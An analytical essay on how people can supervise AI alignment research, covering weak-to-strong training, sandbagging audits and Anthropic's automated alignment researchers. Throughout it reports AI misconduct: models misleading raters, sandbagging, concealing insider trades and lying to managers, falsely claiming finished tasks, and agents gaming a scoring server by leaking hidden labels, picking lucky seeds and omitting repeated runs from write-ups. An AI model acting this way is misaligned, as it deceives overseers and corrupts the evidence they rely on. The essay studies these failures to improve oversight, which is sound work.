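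When Chandna and colleagues removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The original effect therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up as well as on the missing text. They reran only the setting with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also found that the code had truncated about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming models. They accept that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that the original study shows how often models do so in ordinary RLHF.

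In the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common where computing power is limited, and that real raters often have no time to check a long source. They still claimed that the deception was unintended, but granted that "intentionality is a spectrum".

Neither version tested the case that matters most for superhuman research, where the student has the evidence but its supervisor might be unable to check it. In the original training, neither the student nor the reward model had the evidence, and in the corrected training both did. It is still unknown whether a student with that advantage would learn to give correct answers or only convincing ones.

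### Students built to be dishonest

Researchers can build a dishonest model instead of waiting for a scheming one to appear. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes a common method. Researchers train the model on a stronger model's answers when the prompt contains a password, and on a weaker model's answers when it doesn't. Without the password, the trained model performs like the weaker one. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the hidden ability is still there.

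Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used models like these in a contest. One team built five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately performed below their ability) on some tests, and another team had to find them. The second team classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two once it was allowed to train them. But training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored both sandbaggers to full performance, while demonstrations of other tasks did not.

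This result is hopeful when someone can supply a correct demonstration. Taylor and colleagues took theirs from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, so they were not testing weak supervision. A supervisor of superhuman research may have no correct answer to offer. The same training also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

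The forum post *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* reports an experiment in which a weaker model supervised the student through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers. The student, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, was instructed to fail Olympiad mathematics problems and do everything else well. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the training examples, which came from other tasks, such as programming, to imitate a case in which nobody can label the work that matters.

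The student recovered much of its mathematical performance because training had weakened its tendency to follow standing instructions of any kind, not because it had become more honest. It also became less likely to follow harmless instructions, such as using the word "cat" three times. In one version, the researchers trained the student on normal programs paired with requests to fail, hoping it would learn to refuse such requests. Pairing normal programs with requests for pirate-themed comments also restored its mathematical performance. The post calls this weaker instruction-following an "uninteresting reason" for success and says the success would not carry over to models that sandbag without being told to.

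In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied deception that models had not been told or trained to carry out. They placed models in a simulated trading firm, gave them a private tip about a merger, and varied the pressure on them. Many models traded on the tip, hid this in their report, and kept up the deception when a manager asked directly. Teams of three did so twice as often as single models.

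To reduce this, Onyame and colleagues first trained the smaller model in each family on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading. They trained the larger model on the same kind of examples. They then had it write its own responses to new prompts, and adjusted its word-by-word probabilities towards those of the smaller model.

| Runs with persistent deception | Original models | After honesty examples | After supervision by the smaller model |
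|---|---|---|---|
| Single models | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Teams of three | 62% | 30% | 15% |

Three of the seven models in these averages learned from a teacher of their own size, but the four that were larger than their teachers improved too. In this study, then, less capable models helped make stronger ones more honest. But more than half of the fall came from the honesty examples, before the smaller model had supervised anything. Honesty was also easy to recognise, because denying knowledge of a tip is plainly a lie, whereas a supervisor of superhuman research might be unable to tell an honest report from a misleading one. The study didn't test whether a model would try to resist the training.

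Models made dishonest for an experiment can be easier to correct than a real schemer. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may recover its full performance more easily than one that sandbags because of its own goals. The password-locked model has a trained habit that one demonstration can break, while a schemer might adapt to attempts to correct it. But models made dishonest for an experiment can also be harder to catch, because a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to write out any reasoning about it, whereas a schemer that plans in writing might reveal itself to a reader.

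Methods developed on artificial cases may also fail on natural ones. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had been nearly perfect on a model built to write flawed code, and it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained models.

### Why start with a cooperative student?

Using a cooperative student lets researchers study, separately from deception, how to get a capable model to do what people want when their labels are unreliable. If an experiment combined unreliable labels with a deceptive student and failed, nobody could tell which had caused the failure.

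A student with no hidden aim may still need weak labels, because if the supervisor just asks it for the answer, it may not do the task that people have in mind. Getting GPT-3 to give its best health advice was a problem of this kind.

Plain training did poorly on the preference task even though the student wasn't trying to mislead its supervisor, so it would be unlikely to work better with a student that was.

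Researchers can study dishonesty separately, using models built for the purpose. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, says that such models "give us a testing ground for iteration". A method that works on each difficulty alone could then be tested on the difficulties combined.

The trouble is that a method can work well on a cooperative student precisely because it trusts the student. The confidence term, which brought the largest gains on the language tasks, mixes the student's own answer into its training target. Suppose a scheming reviewer calls a dangerous program safe, and the supervisor correctly gives it only a 10% chance of being safe. With α at 0.75, the target becomes:

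0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775

Training would then reinforce the lie even though the supervisor was right. Under plain training, the target would have stayed at 0.1. The method that works best with an honest student could therefore work worst with a dishonest one, and experiments with only passive students would rank the two methods in the wrong order.

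## How far is labelling test questions from judging research?

Nearly all the experiments so far have used questions that somebody could settle, such as whether a program is safe. Someone who supervises research has to make other kinds of judgments.

Suppose an AI agent reports that a new training method cut a model's rate of lying from 20% to 2% on a test of 500 questions. In a labelling task made from this report, people would mark which of the 500 answers were lies. Somebody could get every label right and still not know whether the method works. If the test includes only lies that a grader can catch by looking up the facts, the model may have learned to avoid only those. The effect may also disappear in long conversations or in a larger model. Even if the result holds, the supervisor still has to decide how much it adds to nine other results in deciding whether to release the model.

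A multiple-choice test always includes the right answer among its options, but a reviewer judging a study has to think of the possible faults without a list. The worst fault is often something missing, such as a comparison nobody ran. The test also scores each question separately, so participants never have to combine a hundred answers into one conclusion.

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. A research supervisor's decisions would lead to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming. If that probability looks high enough, the new model joins the workforce that will assess its successor. Researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a setting where it could do serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or models built to misbehave, and judge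 how much these reveal about the powerful model's behavior in such a setting.

Scientists have often judged such matters badly. Nineteenth-century physicists generally believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea only after an 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, since a mistaken assessment might be discovered only after a dangerous model is in use. Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) likewise emphasises that researchers may lack tasks on which they can safely try something, see the outcome and adjust. Bowman's participants got such feedback after every question.

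It is debatable how much of a supervisor's work is this hard. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) points out that a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. A reader who tests robots and other physical AI systems replied to Bowkis and colleagues that engineers in that field can measure whether their tests covered the situations that matter, so they can quantify part of the judgement. The reader accepted that coverage doesn't show whether a test is relevant to alignment.

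### Mistakes that reviewers don't look for

Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's research errors to be harder to find than a person's. They expect training pressure to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss, as described earlier, and they also expect "alien mistakes" that no human colleague would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model under test could see the name. A reviewer would understand the problem at once but might never think to look at file names. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test's style could reveal that it is a test.

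Reviewers may also have to hurry to keep up, and a solution for superhuman systems might depend on concepts that people can't understand at all.

These are predictions, and the errors documented so far are cruder. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite the developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work and stop early, mostly on larger and harder tasks, the ones a supervisor would most want to delegate.

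One commenter expected people to trust AI research less once they noticed that some of it was bad but couldn't tell which parts. A million AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand human-written ones. The main harm would be wasted effort, with false confidence a smaller problem. But that holds only if people discount the research by the right amount, and discounting each paper separately doesn't help much when the papers share a mistake.

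### Ten studies that agree

Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. In one case, their errors are independent. In the other, all ten rest on a single assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they are wrong only if that assumption is false.

| | Independent errors | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong studies | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 65% | 10% |
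| Chance that most are wrong | about 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

Someone who checked the studies one at a time would find the same error rate whether their errors were independent or came from a shared assumption. The difference appears only when a supervisor combines the results. Suppose the supervisor starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and all ten studies report that it is safe. If the studies are independent, each one multiplies the odds of safety by nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1), giving odds of 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If they share the assumption, the odds are 9 to 1, the same as after one study.

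The supervisor usually won't know whether the studies share the assumption, and even a small chance that they do greatly raises the risk. If that chance is 1%, the probability that the model is unsafe is about 1 in 355, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a shared assumption.

Trusting each study less doesn't fix this. A supervisor who treats every study as only 70% reliable, but still as independent, would calculate odds of about 4,800 to 1, when the correct figure might be 9 to 1. The agreement itself is weak evidence that the studies share the assumption. Ten independent studies, each with a 10% chance of error, would all agree only 35% of the time, whereas ten that share the assumption would always agree.

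Bowkis and colleagues point out that some dependencies between studies are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique, but papers can also be dependent as a group even when no two of them are. Dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once. One commenter compared this with the pricing of mortgage-backed investments before 2008. Analysts had estimated how defaults were correlated using data from years when house prices only rose, so their pricing models all seemed right until they failed together.

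A supervisor could ask an agent to select a few key papers, but would then depend on the agent's judgement about which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, a technique from safety engineering that maps how uncertain claims depend on one another. They also suggest having an agent write a few new studies that capture what a large collection found. Researchers would score these by how well another agent could predict the collection's conclusions from them. Another commenter had been building an interface that lists the assumptions and datasets that studies share, but had not yet made a version worth using.

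Debate doesn't solve the problem either. A debate can split the argument for a claim into steps, and a judge can reject the claim by finding one faulty step. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine them. Some of the smaller questions also remain matters of judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on an artificial model is to a real one.

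### Research that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The newsletter *Understanding AI* reported that month that he had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and mathematicians accepted it within about a day.

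*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains why the people who maintain the Lean language's tools and its shared library, Mathlib, were certain of the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as Mathlib states it, not a similar-looking claim. Several separately written programs then checked the proof itself, and one checked all of it in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

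These checkers are extremely weak supervisors in one sense, since none of them could have produced any part of the proof. Their results also didn't depend on the honesty of whoever produced it. They checked an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not interfere. With a checker like this, people can accept superhuman research without being able to judge it, even if its producer is trying to deceive them.

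People still had to make one judgement, whether the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is short, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. A similar proof about an AI model would need a formal definition of "not scheming", and if the definition were poor, the proof could be valid without showing that the model isn't scheming. Judging that definition is the same problem as deciding whether an honesty test measures honesty. The checkers also don't explain the new ideas in the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities left mathematicians to work those out.

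### Experts who already knew the question

Most AI research has no such checker, so somebody has to read it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data differs from what a model has seen before. For each question, the agent had six days, \$3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. Members of the original teams, who knew the questions unusually well, then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

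The agent handled the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. That reviewer had no difficulty judging whether a result extends beyond its setting.

AI reviewers had found many of the same faults during the project. But they listed the serious ones alongside many minor ones, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Noticing a fault was apparently easier than recognising that it ruined the paper. A labelling task doesn't test the second skill, because every question counts the same.

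Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers were well placed to judge the papers, because they had spent months on the same questions and knew their own results. But they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the same people would have recognised a good one. Human reviewers are not very consistent when a paper's quality is less obvious. Kirgis and colleagues cite two tests, in 2014 and 2021, in which the NeurIPS conference had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun.

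*Into the Unknown* (2026) reports a larger test in the natural sciences and scientific computing. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an idea for following up their own work and a list of conditions that any paper on it would have to meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or gave numbers that did not match its own records. The lists made judging easier, but only someone who knew the subject could have written them.

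The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could discover a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But GPT-5.6 Sol's method slowed training down, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the improvement. So even a numerical result depended on decisions about what to compare.

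Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a useless method could score better by luck. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both made their methods sound newer than they were. According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a reviewer could have checked every sentence and still been misled. Epoch's staff found the problem because they had the transcripts and knew what a real success looked like.

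More recent models have not reached the level of a good colleague either. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee. In all these cases, informed people were judging work that was worse than their own, whereas supervisors of superhuman research would be judging work that was better than their own.

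### Is it enough to supervise a human-level researcher?

Jan Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, thinks people may never need to judge research that is far beyond them. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he accepts that aligning superhuman systems is unsolved. Researchers can still read what today's models produce. Once they can't, improving a model will feel like raising its score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Leike also reports that Anthropic spent much of 2025 on overseeing hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. The best guess was that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels, so its methods didn't help either. Bowkis and colleagues would agree with all of this.

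Leike argues that a lot of alignment research can go ahead without solving fuzzy tasks, because researchers have found ways to measure progress. They use performance gap recovered (PGR) for weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight. For the models they release, they use automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Where no measure exists, they could write a list of criteria, have AI researchers optimise for it, and revise it until it becomes hard to game.

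In Bowkis and colleagues' terms, these measures are substitutes whose relevance somebody has to judge, and any flaw in a measure spreads to all the research that optimises for it. One reader replied to Leike that PGR can be computed but doesn't reflect the hard part of the problem. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments, which AI agents are becoming good at, from designing measures, which is theoretical work with no reliable sign of progress. Cotton-Barratt adds that optimising for the best available measures could produce worse models than following researchers' best guess about how to train them. Leike's measures let agents produce results, as the automated weak-to-strong researchers did, but don't show whether a higher score is worth having.

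Leike mainly argues that people need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. They don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. He expects them to be able to read and understand the model's work because it is in their own field. The two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study fit this claim well, as does Epoch's test, in which the models wrote down what they were doing.

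A model doesn't have to be superhuman to make mistakes unlike a person's or to produce more research than anyone can read. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, argued in a comment on Leike's post that the small judgement calls in apparently crisp work are too widespread for people to check, and that copies of the same model will tend to get the same ones wrong. Leike answered that most of these decisions don't matter much, and that people will keep evaluating the important results, so they can notice shared errors and change the instructions. Epoch's test partly supports both positions. Rerunning an experiment was a small decision that distorted the main result, but reviewers who read the transcripts caught it.

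Leike also suggests ways around poor research judgement. Developers could train models on examples of good judgement, let agents try many ideas and keep the interesting findings, or have agents replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication catches chance results, but ten repetitions by copies of one model may all rest on the same assumption, as in the 9-to-1 case above. Choosing the interesting findings also requires the judgement that the agents lack. Leike notes that researchers spend very little of their time on such decisions, but many decisions that take little time determine how valuable months of work will be.

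The last step in Leike's argument is that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level AI researcher could too. Bowkis and colleagues object that people would first have to establish that they could trust this researcher, which takes an overall safety assessment, with all the difficulties of measurement and correlated evidence. The strongest part of Leike's case is that this assessment would still be the easiest they would ever face, since they could read the model's work.

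If Leike is right, people need practice judging large amounts of research at roughly their own level. Sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments instead imitate a supervisor who knows much less than the model.

### Experiments closer to research

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several experiments that would bring the supervisor's task closer to real research while keeping a known answer. The simplest is sandwiching with fuzzy questions, which experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard. Participants might decide whether an experiment supports its conclusion instead of answering an exam question about contract law. Since experts can disagree, the researchers would need several for each question and would have to drop any question on which the experts were divided.

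Bowkis and colleagues propose forecasting sets of related events as practice in combining evidence. They suggest this for AI agents, but people could try it too. A forecaster who treated ten related events as independent would badly misjudge how often all ten happen together, and the outcomes would reveal the error.

Finished research projects can also supply answers, if the model's training ended before they were published. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts tackle such problems with an agent's help, and comparing different teams and methods of review. Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI have each had AI agents attempt such problems, but the people who judged the work already knew what human researchers had found. A sandwiching version could give the agents' papers to reviewers from another field and compare their verdicts with those of the original teams. It would have to include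 some good papers, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored perfectly on the two that Kirgis and colleagues collected.

Such tasks also go out of date. Before Epoch published its results, companies released new models whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method without disclosing this, and it searched the code it was given for the method's name. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older models to avoid this problem.

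In another proposal, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would look for them with AI help. Taylor and colleagues' contest was similar, but its teams hid and looked for abilities in models. Planted errors would give the experimenter an answer key, which research review otherwise lacks, and could help estimate how many errors reviewers miss in ordinary work. Suppose reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors and 40 unplanted ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, there were about 50 unplanted errors, and 10 remain. If the unplanted errors are half as likely to be found, there were about 100, and 60 remain. Training an AI to avoid errors that people notice would make its remaining errors harder to find. That would push the real number towards the second estimate, but the experimenter couldn't work out how far by using planted errors alone.

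## What did supervising automated weak-to-strong researchers show in 2026?

Researchers at Anthropic have already supervised AI agents doing alignment research, and the agents were studying weak supervision itself. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nine agents had spent five days looking for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. They call the agents automated alignment researchers, because they proposed ideas, ran experiments and analysed the results with little human direction. (Wen also led the 2024 study of RLHF and misleading answers, with other co-authors. Leike co-wrote this one.)

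This experiment had two levels of supervision. A small model supervised a larger one, as in the 2023 experiments, while people supervised the agents and had to decide whether a high score came from a better training method or from a trick. The people's job was closer to supervising superhuman research than anything in a sandwiching experiment or the original weak-to-strong design, because they were judging research that the agents produced quickly, and some of the agents tried to game the score.

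### Nine agents and a scoring server

Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own isolated workspace. The agents shared findings on a forum and could download each other's code. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was one with 4 billion. On the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered the least of the performance gap.

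Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. To test a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a separate server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR). Agents could submit predictions an unlimited number of times.

Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 agent-hours and about \$18,000, or \$22 per agent-hour.

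The comparison favours the agents in some ways. The two people tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones, and two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours. The agents could also score their methods on the test questions as often as they liked, and use the results to choose between them. Wen and colleagues accept that this turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to pick a method before testing it on new data. The agents' 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, but the gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is much too large for this to explain all of it.

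People did influence the agents' research by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and reached a PGR of almost three times the human score, still well short of 0.97. More detailed guidance made things worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, agents rushed untested ideas into full experiments, whereas agents left to themselves ran a small check first.

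People proposed research directions for the work, chose the models, built the tests and threw out the results that came from cheating. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described proposing directions as the only meaningful human role, which leaves out much of what people did.

### How one of the methods works

Wen and colleagues give recipes for five of the agents' methods, the best of which had a PGR of 0.93.

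1. Show the strong model each pair of replies in both orders and record its internal activations. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, on those activations without using any labels. The probe looks for a pattern that reverses when the replies swap places, as a real preference between them should.
2. The probe can sort the pairs into two groups, but it can't tell which group means "the first reply is better". Choose the meaning that agrees with the weak supervisor's labels more often than not.
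3. Give each example a weight. If the probe and the weak label agree, use the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, use a small fraction of the lower one. Then draw a new training set in which highly weighted examples appear more often.
4. Train the strong model on the weak labels for this new set, going through it once.
5. Make small random changes to the trained student, and keep adjusting it in whichever direction makes its answers more confident and more consistent when the replies swap places. This step uses no labels either.
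6. Do all this with 16 different random seeds and average the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

The score in step 5 is the average of the following quantity over a sample of examples:

(1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|) × |2p₁ − 1|

Here p₁ is the student's probability that the reply shown first is better, and p₂ is the same probability after the replies swap places. Suppose the student gives 90% to the same reply in both orders, and that reply is shown first initially. Then p₁ is 0.9, p₂ is 0.1, and the score is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A student that gives 90% to whichever reply comes first has p₁ and p₂ both at 0.9, so it scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

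The weak labels determine which way round the student's answer goes and which examples it learns from first. Much of the improvement must come from what the strong model already represents about good replies. This is a legitimate way to get a capable model to do a task, but like the confidence term in the 2023 experiments, it relies on a cooperative student. A student that confidently and consistently preferred misleading replies would also score 0.8 in step 5.

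### Moving the methods to other tasks

To test whether the agents' findings generalized, Wen and colleagues took two methods developed on chat replies and applied them to mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. The researchers allowed themselves to tune each method's settings but not to add or remove parts.

The best method worked on both tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding figure was about double the best that people had achieved by tuning existing methods. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. It depended heavily on the student's answers before training, and those were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

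The researchers tried one of the agents' methods at production scale on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The published accounts disagree about which method was tested in production. Anthropic describes it in a summary as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats that. But in their own post, Wen and colleagues call it one of the top-performing ideas and give its PGR as 0.78. Their account is more specific, so it is probably right. If so, the method that reached 0.97 has not been tested in production, and the disappointing result is weaker evidence against it than Anthropic's summary implies.

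The method they tried treats the weak supervisor as an unreliable witness. It asks the untrained student which reply is better, estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of examples, and combines the two using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. On examples like this one, the supervisor chooses B 60% of the time when B really is better and 40% of the time when A is. The chance that A is better is then:

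(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

The method overrules the supervisor and trains the student to favour A. It then re-estimates the supervisor's error rates from the student's predictions and repeats the process.

If the student had begun at 50%, the same calculation would give A only a 40% chance, and the supervisor's choice would stand. Something similar happened with Sonnet 4, whose initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences in too simple a way, since the model had to name A or B without reasoning first. They also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents used to develop them.

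### Hacks that nobody predicted

Wen and colleagues had tried to make cheating difficult. In the coding task, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that an agent could not predict the label from how hard the problem was. They also collected programs from several models so that one model's style would not reveal the label.

The agents found other shortcuts. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and had the student choose that answer. On coding, agents grouped the programs by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. They also ran the programs against tests, which made both the supervisor and the student unnecessary.

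Other hacks exploited the scoring server. Some agents trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out hidden labels from how the score changed when they altered a prediction. Wen and colleagues state that they had not predicted any of these hacks, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

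Picking lucky results can inflate a score even if no run involves cheating. If a method's true PGR is 0.70 and chance typically moves the measured figure by 0.05 in either direction, the best of 100 runs will usually score above 0.80.

The score can't reveal a hack that raises it. The experiment also had a second set of test questions, drawn from other sources or from harder problems, which should have caught methods that worked only on the training data. It did not catch the dataset shortcuts because those questions contained the same patterns. Someone had to look at how each method worked. Anyone who reads the method can see that a student that always picks the most common answer has learned nothing from its weak supervisor, whatever its PGR.

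Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. It recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. Neither account explains how the researchers found each hack or estimates how many they missed.

Wen and colleagues' main conclusion was that methods should be tested on entirely separate datasets. Choosing the most common answer may work on a second set of mathematics problems as well as the first, so testing on both wouldn't expose that shortcut, but it doesn't help with judging chat replies. They had already partly followed this advice by having the agents develop their methods on the chat data, which was the hardest to hack, and keeping mathematics and coding for checking the results. The figures of 0.94 and 0.47 from those checks are therefore more informative than the 0.97 from the chat data, even though they are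 lower.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the full report on Anthropic's attempt to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and there was no weak supervisor this time. Each method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed on public benchmarks.

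The design applied several lessons from April. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, and they never saw the test examples. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the total score was zero if the model failed to improve on even one of them. Each failure also had another benchmark that was hidden from the agents. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and a monitor compared the paper with the code. The best methods beat the untrained models on all ten hidden benchmarks.

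The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a training method and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The human researchers wrote down an idea for other people to implement, and couldn't revise it after seeing the result. The agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, so it is also more likely to be inflated by luck. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or failed a check on the model's general abilities. Someone running the experiment might have fixed such problems on a second attempt.

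The size of the gap also depends on whether you compare averages or best results. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' average of 85% with an average of 20% for the human proposals. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, and both had the same central idea of training the model to give the answer it would have given without pressure to lie.

Chen and colleagues then gave agents the human ideas as starting points. In 30 runs that began with one of these ideas, the agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different ideas made their methods more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. In the April study, different starting points had helped a great deal. The later agents used a newer model and could read a survey of earlier research before they began,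 so we can't tell from the two studies why the results differed. Still, the job that Clark considered the only meaningful one for people seems to matter less on problems with a clear score.

Choosing the score mattered much more. In one test, agents optimised for a single benchmark of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model is reading, and closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks meant to measure the same weakness, they gained 2.0% on one and lost 11.9% on the other. Three larger runs on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, had similar results. Anyone who saw only the benchmark being optimised would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

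The check on general abilities was also weaker than it sounds. It rejected a method only if the trained model did clearly worse on one of three tests. Each test had a few hundred questions, so a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop alone was small enough to be chance, but if the methods had no real effect and the ten results were independent, the probability of all ten falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The results aren't fully independent, since they share test questions and some of the models, but the methods do seem to have made the models worse at following instructions.

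Anthropic's summary says the fixes improved the benchmarks without degrading capabilities. The more cautious version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, claims only that the fixes largely preserved capabilities, and it drops "reliably" from the title. A supervisor would see why the difference matters only by reading the appendix and combining ten results that each passed the check.

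In a final experiment, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the Opus model had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Developers may eventually rely on a similar arrangement, in which one model helps align its successor. But the two models were very close in ability, and the agent had been optimising for the same audit used to score the result.

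### A good run with cheating, and a bad run with real work

The Anthropic studies report what the agents achieved. Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team runs similar experiments, examined how well supervisors understood what their agents had done. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three cases. In each, four to six Claude agents worked on a problem, usually for around 16 hours, and submitted a couple of hundred pieces of work. The submissions were full of jargon and became harder to understand over the run.

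To see what an agent was doing, the team copied its conversation partway through and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently if it were not competing with the other agents. Another model then rated from 0 to 100 how much the agent was pursuing what the researcher wanted rather than only a high score.

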